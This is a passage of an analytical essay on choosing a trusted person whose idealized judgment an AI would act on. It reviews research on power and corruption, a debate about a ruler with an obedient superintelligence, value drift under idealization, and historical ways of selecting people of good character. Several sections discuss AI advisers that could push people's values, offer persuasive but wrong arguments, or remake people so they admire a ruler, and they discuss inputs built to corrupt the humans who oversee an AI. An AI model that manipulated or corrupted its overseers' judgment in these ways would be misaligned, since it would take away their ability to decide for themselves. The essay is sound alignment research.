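Other experiments support the more hopeful idea that power makes kind people kinder and selfish people more selfish. In one experiment that Serena Chen, Annette Lee-Chai and John Bargh published in 2001, students sat in either a professor's chair or the visitor's chair, then divided some work between themselves and another participant. Students who mostly respond to others' needs took on more of the work when they sat in the professor's chair, while students who mostly keep track of what they are owed took on less.

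*Does power corrupt or enable?* (DeCelles, DeRue and colleagues, 2012) found something similar using moral identity, which is how important being moral is to someone's sense of who they are. The researchers surveyed working adults and ran an experiment in which 102 undergraduates wrote about either a time when they had power or an ordinary day. Each student could then take up to ten points from a shared pool that would run out if people took too many. Those who wrote about an ordinary day took about 6.5 points whatever their moral identity. Among those who wrote about power, students with a weak moral identity took about 7.5 points and those with a strong one took about 5.5.

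If this is right, a real altruist would become more altruistic once other people's expectations stopped mattering, and the panel would only have to choose well. But this conflicts with the Swiss finding that honest leaders changed as much as the rest. The two experiments looked at different traits, honesty and moral identity, and they also created power differently. The Swiss leaders controlled other people's money, while the undergraduates only remembered being powerful.

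Methods that rely on reminders and subtle cues have a poor record. Replication Index's *Elderly Priming* (2026) reviews attempts to reproduce Bargh's best-known finding, that people walk more slowly after reading words associated with old age. For years, researchers who failed to reproduce it claimed to have discovered special conditions under which it worked. Large preregistered studies then failed to find it at all. Sitting in a professor's chair is a similar cue, so Chen's result also deserves caution.

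Writing about a memory is less subtle, but it has problems too. *Effects of Participant Displeasure on the Social-Psychological Study of Power* (2019) tested this method online. It did not find the lift in mood that theory predicts, and recall worked less well than another way of making people feel powerful. The entry *From Power to Inaction* in FORRT's catalogue of replications lists one attempt to repeat a study of power and mixed feelings, and that attempt failed. Lammers et al., who include leading researchers on power, argue that recall affects behaviour only under certain conditions, such as when the memory comes easily. They may be right, but explanations of this kind also sustained belief in elderly priming, so this one needs testing on new data.

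The most relevant summary is a Chinese meta-analysis, *The effects of state power on prosocial behavior* (Zhu, He and Sun, 2024), which combined 106 results from 48 papers, with 14,871 participants, to test whether a temporary feeling of power makes people more or less helpful. It found no reliable effect overall. The average effect was slightly negative whether the feeling was induced by assigned roles (−0.10 standard deviations), recalled memories (−0.03) or word cues (−0.22), but all three averages were compatible with zero.

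Visibility seemed to matter much more. Powerful people were more helpful than others when someone could see what they did (+0.75) and less helpful in private (−0.37), though the private result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. That pattern would be bad news for a role someone performs alone. But the positive figure rests on only ten results, and four of them look like two experiments counted twice, once from a thesis and once from a journal article. Some rows of the published table also pair a negative effect with an error range that is entirely positive. The private result is therefore little more than a reason for concern.

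Some recent findings are more encouraging. *Elevated power promotes prosocial behavior more than elevated status* (2025) reports experiments with 824 people in which those in powerful roles were more willing to help others at the expense of their own reputation than those in roles that carried only prestige. In a further study of 150 people, those who felt more powerful gave away more money anonymously. But the comparison with prestige doesn't show whether powerful people are more helpful than ordinary people, and the people who felt powerful may already have been more generous.

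The largest review, *The approach-inhibition theory of power* (2025), covers 813 samples and almost 270,000 people. It supports the view that power draws attention to rewards, improves mood and loosens inhibitions, with mood accounting for most of the effect. Weaker inhibitions could make a generous person more generous as easily as they could make a bully worse. So, on balance, the evidence seems to favour the idea that power mostly frees people to do what they already wanted. But the evidence that it frees good people to be better is much weaker than the evidence that ordinary people take more when they can.

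### Who wants the job?

Economists have used a private dice-rolling game meant to measure honesty to study who is attracted to office. Rema Hanna and Shing-Yi Wang (2017) had more than 600 final-year students in Bangalore roll a die 42 times each, so an implausibly high total strongly suggested lying. Students who seemed to cheat were more likely to want a government job. The game also appeared to reflect behavior at work, since government nurses with suspicious totals were more often absent without permission. Selecting the most able applicants would not have made the pool more honest.

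Sebastian Barfort and colleagues (2019) ran a similar game with students in Denmark, one of the least corrupt countries in the world, and found the opposite. The more honest students wanted to work for the state. The dishonest students cared more about money and preferred better-paid jobs in private companies. They concluded that higher public salaries would attract more dishonest applicants.

The two results are consistent if people who cheat go wherever they expect to gain most, which in India may include jobs with a chance of bribes. Neither study is about supreme power, and students may not follow the careers they say they plan. Still, the results suggest that particular jobs attract the corrupt, rather than power itself. If so, that supports creating a role that offers its holder no personal gain, since one that promised a private galaxy would attract people more like the students in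 Bangalore than those in Copenhagen.

Plato thought the best-governed city would be the one whose rulers were least eager to rule. A panel could follow him by approaching people who haven't applied, but it should not treat reluctance as proof of virtue. An altruist who believed they would do the job better than the alternatives ought to want it, and a clever egoist who knew the panel preferred reluctant people would pretend to be reluctant.

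### Would secure power be different?

All of this evidence comes from people with limited power. In a 2026 debate on LessWrong with a writer who uses the name cousin_it, AI alignment researcher Seth Herd argued that unlimited power would have nearly the opposite effect. The two exchanged drafts privately for about a month, revising in response to each other over roughly ten rounds, and published when neither wanted to change anything more.

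Herd notes that no ruler has ever been safe. Monarchs who lost power often faced death or torture, as did their families, and fear and rivalry made rulers worse. Flatterers also kept them badly informed. In the Soviet Union, a regional party chief promised Khrushchev that he could triple meat production, and did it by slaughtering so many animals that output collapsed in later years. Herd thinks mistakes like this have killed many more people under dictators than malice has. A ruler with an obedient and honest superintelligent AI would have no rivals to fear, no shortage of resources and no reason to be ignorant.

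Herd expects power to improve people's motives under those conditions, because most people wish others more good than harm. With security, centuries to think and a truthful adviser, they should become kinder as well as better behaved. Habryka's argument about Putin also depended on removing the threat of a coup, but Herd goes further by predicting that safety would improve the ruler's character. Herd puts the chance of a truly horrible ruler at 1% to 10% for the people most likely to control such an AI. By the earlier break-even rule, a 1% risk is acceptable only if the horrible outcome is less than 99 times as bad as the good one is good, and a 10% risk only if it is less than 9 times as bad.

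Herd defends a single ruler mainly as less dangerous than many people having obedient superintelligences at once, but does not recommend this arrangement. Both writers would prefer that nobody build a superintelligence that simply obeys.

cousin_it's best example is Leopold II, who treated Belgians fairly well and the people of the Congo horribly. He was the same man with the same temperament in both places, but in Belgium others could check him. Herd replies that Leopold wanted rubber, and that a ruler with unlimited wealth would have no such motive. cousin_it answers with the Native Americans, whose labour the early United States did not need. A ruler who doesn't need people may have no reason to exploit them, but has no reason to keep them around either.

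A commenter made a sharper version of this complaint, and thought Herd had shown only that powerful people hurt others for profit or pleasure rather than for no reason. On this view, decency means not hurting people even when there is something to gain, so removing the gain would hide the ruler's indifference without changing it. Herd would say that indifference is good enough when generosity requires no sacrifice. That may be true of food and medicine, but it is less convincing when the ruler wants something only other people can supply, such as obedience.

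The laboratory leaders bear on the first part of Herd's argument. Their position was very secure: nobody could take the role from them, the followers couldn't retaliate or even find out who they were, and everyone knew exactly what each choice would cost. Many behaved selfishly anyway, so fear is not needed to explain why people misuse power. But these leaders could gain only by taking from others, and the experiments can't show what they would have done if everyone could have had plenty. Such short experiments also can't test the prediction of improvement over centuries.

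One older experiment is more favourable to Herd. Michel Handgraaf and colleagues (2008) had people offer a share of some money to a recipient who could respond to a poor offer by reducing what both of them received. Offers fell as the researchers weakened this ability, but rose again when the recipient had no power at all, apparently because people began to feel responsible for someone who depended on them completely. So absolute power over someone may affect people differently from a large advantage. But being just as helpless did not protect the followers in the Swiss experiment.

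Other readers doubted that a comfortable ruler would improve. One argued that moral progress often comes from hard work and unpleasant experiences, which people rarely seek out unless they have to. Few people would expect a child to grow into the best version of themselves if, from the age of three, they got whatever they asked for and never met a difficulty they didn't request. Herd answers that a ruler who lives for centuries has many chances to ask the AI for help in becoming wiser.

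Time alone is not enough, as the same reader pointed out, because the ruler might ask for something else first. Suppose that on any given day there is a chance *a* that the ruler asks to become wiser, and a chance *b* that they ask for some change to themselves that ends their interest in the question for good. Then

chance that wisdom comes first = a / (a + b).

If *a* is 1 in 1,000 and *b* is 1 in 100, the answer is 1 in 11, however long the ruler lives. Herd gives reasons to think *a* is not zero, but the answer depends on how *a* compares with *b*, which nobody knows.

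Relying on an honest AI adviser is another weak point, because the ruler may reject it or soften its advice. cousin_it expects rulers to refuse any AI that second-guesses them. Herd thinks getting flattery from the AI would be harder than ordinary self-deception, because the ruler would have to ask for it outright and would remember having done so. But Herd also grants that leaders collect flatterers, avoid people who raise painful questions, and might well tell the AI to go easy on them.

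Even an adviser that never lied would have to choose what to bring up. One commenter imagined an AI that points out every contradiction in what the ruler says and nudges them towards a tidy, impartial ethics. Another AI could truthfully tell the same ruler that they would feel more fulfilled if they studied Confucianism, or an ideology that an AI had designed to be satisfying. If the outcome depends on which AI the ruler gets, the adviser's values partly determine it. This seems the strongest objection to relying on a trusted person, because it applies however good that person is.

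Finally, many people who have never been in physical danger still worry constantly about what others think of them, so even a ruler who is safe might control what people say and believe in order to stay admired. Herd accepted this as a real concern, but thought the easiest way to be popular would be to give people good lives. It might be even easier to alter people so that they admire the ruler, and Herd conceded that an AI could do this.

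### A person who is only consulted

A trusted person whom an AI models and consults would not have to govern, as Herd's ruler would, and might not know that their answers matter. Much of what tempted the laboratory leaders would be absent, because the person would not earn money from an answer. But the person would still have enormous power by Sturm and Antonakis's definition, because their judgment would decide what happens to everyone.

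How much power changes the person's motives may depend on whether they know they have it. In the second Swiss experiment, students who didn't yet know their role judged what a responsible leader should do, and 97% rejected the selfish option. Most of those who later gained power chose it at least once. If the AI asked the trusted person what someone in charge ought to do, it would get the better answer. The students had approved of fairness when they had nothing to give up, which is a poor sign in a leader but does little harm in an adviser, because the AI would do the acting and the adviser would not have to resist anything.

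Keeping the person ignorant has drawbacks. Someone who thinks a question is only an exercise may not bother to think hard about it. The person may also work out the truth, as Christiano expected his hypothetical person to do. Somebody would also have to maintain the deception, and whoever controlled what the person was told would gain part of the power.

HCH would keep most copies of Hugh ignorant of their power in a more natural way, by splitting up the work. A copy who estimates the wind on one air route has no sense of ruling anything, even if his answer eventually feeds into a decision about the whole world. But splitting the work would not protect the copy at the top, because he sees the original question and puts the pieces together.

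If the person does know, a panel could at least use a brain scan taken before the selection began, when nobody had yet flattered them, deferred to them or told them they might decide the future.

A panel could also try to measure how a person's answers change when they know the panel will act on them. It could ask a living candidate many small questions, truthfully telling them that it would act on some of the answers and not on others, and compare the two sets. A large gap would be a warning. This would work for a grant or a local dispute, but a living person can't rehearse deciding the fate of the universe. A model of the person could, if some runs were told that the verdict was binding and others that it wasn't, but this requires the means to run the model, which nobody ever has in Christiano's 2012 plan.

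## Would idealization change what the person wants?

A selection panel can examine candidates only as they are now, but the AI would act on what the chosen person would judge after idealization. Power might not change someone's motives, but idealization is meant to change the person, so somebody has to decide which parts of them must stay the same.

### What idealization is meant to keep

In 1952 Roderick Firth proposed that an act is right if an ideal observer would approve of it. This observer knows every non-moral fact, can imagine them all vividly, has no personal stake or special feelings towards anyone, judges consistently, and is otherwise a normal human. Firth built the observer from these qualities rather than from an actual person, so if he were right, it would hardly matter who was chosen for the trusted role. Richard Brandt objected in 1955 that normal people from different cultures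 might have all these qualities and still disagree.

Peter Railton's 1986 account starts from a particular person. Lonnie, a traveller, feels ill and craves milk, not realizing that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus has the same underlying motives but knows everything about Lonnie's body and circumstances, and he would want Lonnie to want clear fluids. Railton asks what Lonnie-Plus would want for the ill Lonnie, not for himself.

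Railton meant this as an account of a person's own good, whereas his account of moral rightness gives weight to the interests of everyone affected. A trusted person starts out like Lonnie, with one individual's motives, but has to end up about as impartial as Firth's observer. The panel is assuming that the altruism it has verified will make the person that impartial.

Adding to a person's knowledge can change their motives, because human beliefs, habits and wishes are tangled together. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines a robot without this problem, whose goal of making paperclips sits in its own slot, so that engineers could increase its intelligence without changing the goal. *Value drift threat models*, an essay on how AI systems might lose their values, argues that someone who turned a human into a superintelligence without caring about that human's values would probably destroy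 many of those values.

### Can one mind know every life?

David Sobel argued in 1994 that no single adviser could be fully informed, because some kinds of knowledge exclude others. To know what it is like to be an Amish farmer who has never seriously considered another life, you have to know little about other lives. Sobel considered an adviser who lives each life in turn, forgets it before starting the next, and gets all the memories back at the end. He doubted that someone who remembered thousands of lives could compare them well.

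Connie Rosati added in 1995 that what people get out of an experience depends on their temperament. A restless person who spends a year in a monastery learns only what monastic life is like for a restless person. An adviser who could appreciate every life would need a personality so different from the original person's that the person would have little reason to accept its advice. Sobel also worried that such an adviser might see our present lives as we see life after severe brain damage, and think we would be better off dead.

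Both were writing about what is good for one person. The trusted person would have to judge what is good for everyone, including people whose pleasures they could never share. HCH doesn't solve this, because every copy of Hugh has Hugh's temperament. An altruist could avoid much of the difficulty by letting people judge their own lives, which requires far less knowledge than ranking those lives. But somebody would still have to decide what to do when people's choices conflict, and what kinds of people there should be.

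### Many possible idealized selves

In 2021 Carlsmith imagined a version of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy. This "galaxy Joe" wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of light that compute something he can't explain to the original Carlsmith. He says it is a bit like happiness, or abstract jazz, though it probably isn't conscious. The alternative is a world of happy puppies. Carlsmith knows he would prefer the light if he went through the process that produced galaxy Joe, but he isn't sure whether that is a reason to prefer it now.

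His example of the novel is closer to the panel's problem. Suppose a book contains no falsehoods or logical errors, yet regularly turns its readers into egoists, and an altruist learns that it would do the same to them. Should their idealization include reading it? They would call it brainwashing before reading it but say afterwards that it had opened their eyes.

Carlsmith discusses the view that there is no independent truth about value, and that what is valuable for a person is simply what their idealized self would value. On this view, nothing outside the idealization procedures can show which one is right. If there were an independent truth, the better procedure would be the one that got closer to it.

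The person's own opinions don't settle which procedure to use either. Their opinions about how to reflect may conflict, and some people would prefer a procedure that protects their current beliefs from evidence. Asking the idealized self whether the procedure was good is circular, and almost any procedure would pass that test, since successfully brainwashed people are also glad it happened. Adding checks doesn't help much. If ten copies of the person think for a thousand years, and ten more check each step, Carlsmith sees no reason to stop there rather than at a hundred copies or a billion years.

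The different procedures may still agree about a lot. Carlsmith thinks that none of his remotely plausible idealized selves would want to torture cats or eat as many bricks as possible. In his 2004 account, Yudkowsky uses "spread" to mean how unpredictable someone's extrapolated volition is, and says an AI should be more cautious where the spread is wide. For a trusted person, this approach could rule out many terrible outcomes while leaving open which good one to choose. It would not help if most paths led the person to the egoist novel.

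If different paths of idealization lead to different conclusions, whoever designs the procedure can influence the outcome, much as an AI adviser can by choosing what to bring up. Even a panel that had found a perfect altruist would have to examine the designer's motives.

### Human values far from experience

Wei Dai reaches a similar worry from machine learning. Learned systems often fail under distributional shift, when conditions differ from those they trained on, and on adversarial examples, which are inputs crafted to cause mistakes. Dai sees no reason to expect human values to be more robust, because evolution and upbringing also shaped them on a narrow range of cases. The wiki page *Human safety problem* quotes one formulation, in which a person is "safe" only in the sense of having passed certain tests on that narrow range.

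Dai's example is a computer game in which creatures that seem sentient have evolved by accident. Is it all right to switch the game off? Does it matter whether you save it first, whether you ever plan to run the saved copy, or whether identical copies are running elsewhere in the galaxy? Most people have no steady instincts about these questions. Leaving the game running isn't a safe default either, since the computer might do far more good running something else.

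Even an AI that sincerely wanted to help could make this worse. It might offer people pleasures as hard to resist as the strongest addictions, or give them so much power so quickly that their moral development can't keep up. If they asked for help with ethics, it might give them arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive. Searching for whatever a person would like best could amount to searching for inputs that make their judgment fail.

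The researcher Rohin Shah thought the comparison with machine learning was weaker than it looked, because people have explicit reasoning as well as quick intuitions, and that reasoning has worked in conditions very unlike those in which humans evolved. Dai agreed that reasoning and intuition can check each other, and that people feel confused when the two conflict. But both can be wrong in the same direction, and Dai cites cults and Nazism as cases where ordinary human persuaders misled people despite both.

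A small experiment supports the idea that well-meant help can shift values. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), participants discussed a dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The researchers told the chatbots to act as thinking partners and not to advocate values, recommend an action or settle the dilemma. People's priorities still moved towards personal concerns, such as achievement and independence, relative to social ones, such as care for others. The change was temporary, and people's broader values usually take years to change. But if ten minutes of neutral conversation can shift people's priorities in one direction, centuries of conversation with an AI or with copies of oneself might shift them much more.

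### Can a short consultation corrupt someone?

HCH divides the thinking among a vast number of copies of the person, each of whom works for only a short time. Christiano explains in *universality and security amplification* why this might protect their values. He imagines that on one day in a million he would be struck by an urge to watch the world burn. If three copies work together and the urge strikes each independently, the chance that two have it on the same day is about 3 in a trillion, so the others can usually outvote the bad one. But voting may not protect against a clever argument for sabotage, because the same argument may convince all the copies.

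His remedy is to split up the inputs as well as the work, so that no copy ever sees a whole corrupting message. He measures the complexity of a question Q as

k(Q) = −log µ(Q),

where µ(Q) is the chance that a person picking questions at random, by any of the harmless methods they might use, would come up with Q. Common questions are therefore simple, and rare ones are complex. If the simplest message that could corrupt a person is more complex than the simplest useful questions, the group can keep breaking questions into pieces until every piece is below the danger level.

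A piece is simpler than the original question if it could have come from many different questions. "When did this happen?" might be part of a question about the Great Depression or the Spanish flu. In Christiano's model, if each question has 16 pieces, a piece is simpler when someone who saw only that piece would have less than a 1 in 32 chance of guessing the original.

Christiano thinks people could test the danger level directly. Someone who writes a question every thirty seconds for a working year produces about 200,000 of them, so ten people produce 2 million. Testers looking for corrupting questions might find them 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling would, so their 2 million questions could be as thorough a test as 100 million random ones. He feels pretty safe assuming that 100 million random questions contain no attack on a careful person, and pretty unsafe assuming it of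 10³⁰. By Claude Shannon's estimate, English text carries roughly one bit of information per letter, so the chance of a particular 100-letter message is about 1 in 10³⁰. An argument is less rare than any one wording of it, because many wordings might work, but a page of moral philosophy could still be far rarer than anything the testers had covered.

The group also loses abilities when questions are split. If no copy may read a whole French sentence, the translation gets worse, and after enough splitting the group may only be able to suggest buying a dictionary. Christiano accepts this and hopes the group can recover what it needs from outside sources. The loss may be more serious in ethics, because someone who reads only one line of a bereaved parent's letter may learn nothing from it, even though the line is unlikely to corrupt them.

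Another researcher proposed a related defence to Dai, arguing step by step. Suppose that almost no ordinary page of text can corrupt a certain person within an hour. Then a copy of that person who reads such pages for an hour writes an uncorrupted answer, the next copy reads that answer, and so on. Dai replied that copies have to pass on what they learn if they are to match a person who thinks for years, and one of them might pass on a mistaken philosophical epiphany. Averaging over many copies would remove the mistake if it happened by chance, but not if this person was prone to it. The system's answers also aren't ordinary pages. Someone could ask a series of innocent-looking questions and assemble the answers into a page that corrupts the next reader. The other researcher admitted having no good response.

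Christiano takes the problem seriously but thinks it matters less than building AI systems that try to do what their users want. He points out that over the past few centuries, compulsory schooling, new kinds of work, weaker family ties and the decline of religion have changed people's values without anyone choosing the changes, and perhaps by more than AI will. This is a fair point about humanity as a whole, but it is less reassuring about one trusted person, because past societies contained many people who changed in different directions and could argue with each other.

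### Two hundred small changes

Suppose the panel chooses Maria, who cares as much about a stranger's good as about a friend's. During her idealization she meets a long series of arguments. One convinces her that promises to friends create special duties, another that strangers are usually the best judges of their own needs, and another that it is arrogant to interfere in the lives of distant people. After each argument, she gives strangers 2% less weight than before. She accepts each change because she finds the argument good and her new view only slightly different from the previous one.

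After *n* changes, a stranger's weight relative to a friend's is 0.98ⁿ.

| Changes accepted | Weight of a stranger relative to a friend |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.82 |
| 35 | 0.49 |
| 100 | 0.13 |
| 200 | 0.02 |

Suppose the original Maria would have been horrified by anyone who valued strangers less than half as much as friends. The 35th change takes her past that point, but the Maria who decides on it has already changed 34 times and sees only another 2% drop. By the end, a stranger counts for about a fiftieth as much as a friend, and Maria may sincerely believe that she has grown wiser.

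The changes add up because they all go the same way. If each were equally likely to raise or lower the weight by 2%, the weight after 200 changes would typically be between about 0.75 and 1.33. So the number of changes matters less than whether something keeps pushing them in one direction, such as convenience, a taste for tidy theories, or a companion who always argues the same side.

Evolutionary debunking arguments could greatly change what a person wants. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad discuss the claim that we should distrust some of our values because evolution gave them to us for reasons unrelated to whether they are correct, and they note that such arguments recommend drastic revisions. One person might conclude that favouring family is an evolutionary accident and become more impartial. Another might conclude the same about compassion.

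Moral progress can build up through small changes, just as corruption can. A Roman slave owner who became 2% more doubtful about slavery each year would eventually support abolition. His younger self would have found that absurd, so the change counts as value drift too. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), a paper on aligning AI systems and institutions together, argues more generally that guarding against harmful drift requires a view about which values are better.

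*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, proposes criteria for drawing the line without such a view. It counts a change as genuine moral learning if the user reflects on the AI's perspective, integrates it thoughtfully and feels that the new view truly represents their values. It also counts correcting a factual mistake as legitimate. These criteria are sensible for conversations that last an afternoon, but Maria would meet all of them at every step.

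### Would idealization improve a mediocre person?

Habryka and Herd both expect security and reflection to make most people better. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) proves the weaker claim that, under broad conditions, a rational agent can expect to benefit from refining its values if this doesn't take too many resources. The reasoning resembles the standard argument for gathering information. Suppose Maria rates one project at 10 and another at 9, and further thought is equally likely to move the second rating to 13 or to 5. If she decides now, she gets 10. If she thinks first, she takes the second project when it turns out to be worth 13 and the first otherwise, for an average of 11.5.

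This works only if Maria's new ratings are more accurate than her old ones. If persuasion sometimes leads her to rate a project 13 when it is really worth 5, trusting that rating makes her worse off. If this happens in more than three-eighths of the cases where she ends up at 13, she would do better not to think about it at all. The theorem assumes a rational agent, so it can't show whether her reflection will be sound.

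The hope that idealization would improve people is also in tension with the search for an altruist. A process that could make an ordinary person good would have to be able to change motives, so it could change an altruist's too. This would be safe if the process led nearly everyone to similar good values, but then there would be little need to choose carefully. The panel's work matters most if people would end up with different values, and in that case improvement is not guaranteed.

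Christiano's 2012 plan would carry over the whole person, including their biases and blind spots. One writer on AI goals has instead proposed working out the standards a person uses when reasoning about what they ought to do, and extrapolating only those. This would remove moods and vanity from the process, but it would require a theory of which mental processes count as correct moral reasoning, and an error in that theory would affect every answer.

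### Short steps and familiar surroundings

Shorter steps make it easier to see what each change does. In Christiano's later scheme, the person estimates every hour how much of their values they have lost. A sudden desire to burn the world down would be noticeable, and so would a crude attempt at brainwashing. Gradual drift is harder to catch, because the person making the estimate has already changed. Maria sees each change as learning, so she would report no loss every time.

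Familiar surroundings could reduce the pressure. Dai has suggested basing an AI's final goal on idealized humans who live as simulated minds in a safe, ordinary environment with other people, out of reach of anyone who wants to manipulate them. The AI would learn from actual people in the meantime, and could fall back on the idealized humans if the actual people became corrupted. Shah at first doubted that people reasoning from a safe distance would judge hard situations better than people facing them. Christiano answered that the idealized humans could choose any experience they thought they needed, once they felt ready. The protection therefore depends on how well they judge when they are ready.

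### A veto for the earlier self

The earlier self could also keep a veto. Before idealization begins, someone stores a copy of the original Maria, and no conclusion takes effect unless that copy approves. In the May 2026 discussion on LessWrong, one participant similarly wanted his mind to return to its current state and reflect on what had gone wrong if his future self ever filled the universe with paperclips or torture chambers. Another suggested trying out each major change for a while and then restoring the earlier self, who would read a record of the trial and decide whether to make the change permanent. Trials would have to be long enough to catch disasters that develop slowly as well as sudden ones.

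Each version of Maria has to be compared with the original. If each version asks only the one before it, all 200 changes go through, but the original stops at the 35th if she reviews the total change every time.

She would also stop the Roman. He would listen to the case for abolition, find its conclusion monstrous, and refuse. His objection would be sincere and, by his own standards, well founded. A veto that always works therefore limits the idealized judgment to what the person could accept before being idealized, which removes much of the reason for idealizing anyone.

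How much this costs depends on how good present values are. Suppose the original self rejects a verdict, and let *c* be the chance that the verdict came from corruption and not from real learning. Count a correct verdict as worth 1, a corrupted one as −*k*, and the world that results from the veto as *v*. Then the veto is better when

c > (1 − v) / (1 + k).

| A corrupted verdict would be | Present values achieve 90% of what is possible | Present values achieve 1% |
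|---|---|---|
| as bad as an empty future (k = 0) | veto if c is above 10% | above 99% |
| as bad as the best future is good (k = 1) | above 5% | above about 50% |
| 100 times as bad (k = 100) | above 0.1% | above 1% |

A 2026 Forethought essay argues that a future based on something near current values would probably miss almost all possible value. If so, the right-hand column applies, and a veto is worth having mainly to prevent cruel outcomes. Someone who thinks ordinary decency already achieves most of what matters would use the veto much more readily.

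The veto has two further weaknesses. The later self may be unable to explain its reasons, as galaxy Joe was, which leaves the original to choose between trusting it blindly and refusing everything unfamiliar. Or the later self may be much cleverer than the original and no longer kind, in which case it can probably persuade the original not to use the veto. Sending the question back for another round of reflection doesn't solve this, because an argument that convinces every new copy might be correct or might only be very good at persuading this particular person.

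A narrower veto would give up less. The panel chose Maria for her concern for others, so the original Maria might block only conclusions that abandon that concern. One reader of Carlsmith suggested something similar for people who are sure they want to be altruistic but unsure what altruism requires. A veto like this would have stopped Maria's drift, and it would have let the Roman extend his concern to slaves, as long as it did not cover his other values.

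Even the narrow version can block learning. Carlsmith describes Alfred, who wants his puppy to be happy and doesn't know that it is an unconscious robot. When Alfred learns the truth, he should stop worrying about its happiness, but a rule against caring about fewer beings would forbid that change. The original could make an exception for changes that depend only on facts, and whether a being is conscious may look like a factual question. But corrupted reasoning could easily lead to a wrong answer, and a hostile argument about this question would do the most damage.

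### What the present person tells us

Let *p* be the chance that the chosen person is a real altruist, *s* the chance that an altruist's concern survives idealization, and *u* the chance that idealization gives such concern to someone who lacked it. Then

chance that the idealized person is an altruist = p × s + (1 − p) × u.

If *s* is 90% and *u* is 50%, a panel that is 99% sure of its choice gets a result of 89.6%. Complete certainty would raise that only to 90%, whereas raising *s* to 95% would bring it to about 94.6%. As long as *u* is lower than *s*, the result can't exceed *s*, however well the panel knows the candidate. If a bad outcome is as bad as a good one is good, the earlier standard of keeping 90% of the value allows a 5% chance of failure, so *s* must be at least 95%.

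Ordinary tests of character reveal little about *s*, because they measure what people are like and not how they change. Brent Roberts and Wendy DelVecchio (2000) combined 152 long-term studies of personality and found that traits become more stable with age. The correlation between scores taken about seven years apart rose from 0.54 in the college years to 0.74 between the ages of 50 and 73, which favours an older candidate. But even at 0.74, people can change rank. If each seven-year period brought equally large and independent changes, the correlation would fall to about 0.05 after seventy years. Real correlations seem to level off well before falling that low, but no study has followed people through centuries of argument.

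The best evidence would be how the candidate has already changed. A panel could look at what happened when they lost a faith, met a strong case for selfishness, or learned that a cause they had worked for was doing harm. It could check whether facts or new friends changed their minds, and whether they still cared about the people the old cause was meant to help. Openness alone is not enough, since among the effective altruists studied by Law and colleagues, those more willing to change their minds tended to give less. The panel could also ask candidates which changes in themselves they would refuse to accept, and use the answers to write the veto. Most people have gone through only a few such upheavals, so the panel would be predicting the effect of thousands of arguments from three or four past changes.

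## Is there any accepted way to choose such a person?

There is no accepted way. Nobody has ever had to fill this role, but several institutions have tried to recognize outstanding character or keep dangerous people away from great power. All of them check something narrower than whether a person's concern for others would survive power and idealization.

### Plato's guardians

In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates plans a city whose rulers come from a class of guardians. Guardians must keep the conviction that they should always do what they think best for the city. Socrates says people lose a conviction against their will through argument, time, pain or grief, or when pleasure or fear bewitches them. The founders should therefore watch future guardians from childhood and expose them to all of these. They set tasks in which a child is likely to forget the conviction or be tricked out of it. They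 also lead the children into frights and then into pleasures, much as trainers take colts into noise to see which are timid. In a later book, the trial continues until the age of fifty and includes fifteen years in junior offices.

A pretender would have to keep up the act for most of a lifetime. Guardians also own no private property, so office brings them little personal gain. But the trial tests loyalty to a conviction the city has taught, so a fanatic would pass easily, and someone persuaded out of it by a good argument would fail. The trusted person needs to keep caring about others while being open to argument about nearly everything else.

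Plato expected his own procedure for choosing rulers to break down eventually. In Book VIII of the *Republic*, the rulers miscalculate the right season for having children, pick their successors from a worse generation, and the city starts to decay.

Plato's preference for reluctant rulers is also less of a test than it sounds. The philosophers in his city are reluctant because their education has given them something better to do, so the city produces reluctance rather than selecting for it. Plato has them take office "as a stern necessity". Earlier in the dialogue, Socrates says that rulers need wages, which may be money, honour or a penalty for refusing, and that for the best people the penalty is having to live under someone worse. Someone who sits for a brain scan and then goes home gives up almost nothing, so a panel would learn less from their reluctance.

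### Yao's trial of Shun

The *Canon of Yao*, a chapter of the ancient Chinese *Book of Documents*, describes how the legendary emperor Yao chooses a successor. His ministers first suggest his son, but Yao rejects him as insincere and quarrelsome. They then suggest an official, but Yao rejects him because he speaks well and acts otherwise. Finally they name Shun, a poor unmarried man who has kept the peace at home with an obstinate father, a deceitful stepmother and an arrogant half-brother.

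The emperor Yao marries his two daughters to Shun to see how Shun behaves in private. Yao gives him a series of offices, has him receive visiting lords, and sends him into a mountain forest, where Shun keeps his way through wind and thunder. After three years Yao offers him the throne. Shun protests that he isn't worthy, then governs on Yao's behalf for 28 years until Yao dies.

A modern panel could copy much of this. Yao starts with what people say about a man with no position, places observers in his household, and increases his power in steps while someone above him can still take it back. The weak point is that Shun presumably knew what he stood to gain, at least after the weddings.

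Other versions are darker. The philosopher Han Fei, writing in the third century BC, said that Shun had forced Yao from the throne, and surviving fragments of another early chronicle, the *Bamboo Annals*, report that Shun imprisoned him. Historians treat all of these accounts as legend. But a usurper's admirers would have had good reason to write something like the *Canon of Yao*, and a panel relying on a successful person's biography faces the same difficulty, since admirers may have shaped it.

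### Saints

The Catholic Church usually waits at least five years after someone's death before it considers declaring them a saint. The local bishop then gathers testimony and the person's writings. Officials and theologians in Rome examine whether the person practised virtues such as charity, justice and courage to a heroic degree, and the pope makes the decision. Prospero Lambertini, an eighteenth-century Church lawyer who became Pope Benedict XIV, thought people showed heroic virtue by doing promptly, easily and with pleasure what others find very hard. His standard describes a lasting disposition as well as good deeds, so it comes closer than most standards to what the trusted role needs.

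Waiting until a candidate has died means they can't use the title or later do something to discredit it. It also gives witnesses time to speak. When Jean Vanier died in May 2019, many people already thought of him as a future saint because he had founded the L'Arche communities for people with intellectual disabilities. Less than a year later, L'Arche published an inquiry that found he had sexually exploited six women, and a longer report in 2023 raised the number to at least 25.

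A panel that needs a living person can't wait until that person dies to investigate them. But Christiano's 2012 plan needs only data from a brain scan. If such scans became possible, a panel could store scans of many people and investigate each donor after their death. The panel would have to wait decades, and donors who knew the purpose of the scans would still have some reason to pretend to be trustworthy.

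### Rescuers

Since 1963 Yad Vashem, Israel's Holocaust memorial, has given the title Righteous Among the Nations to non-Jews who risked their lives, freedom or position to save Jews. A commission examines survivors' testimony and documents and rejects people who helped in return for payment. More than 28,000 people hold the title.

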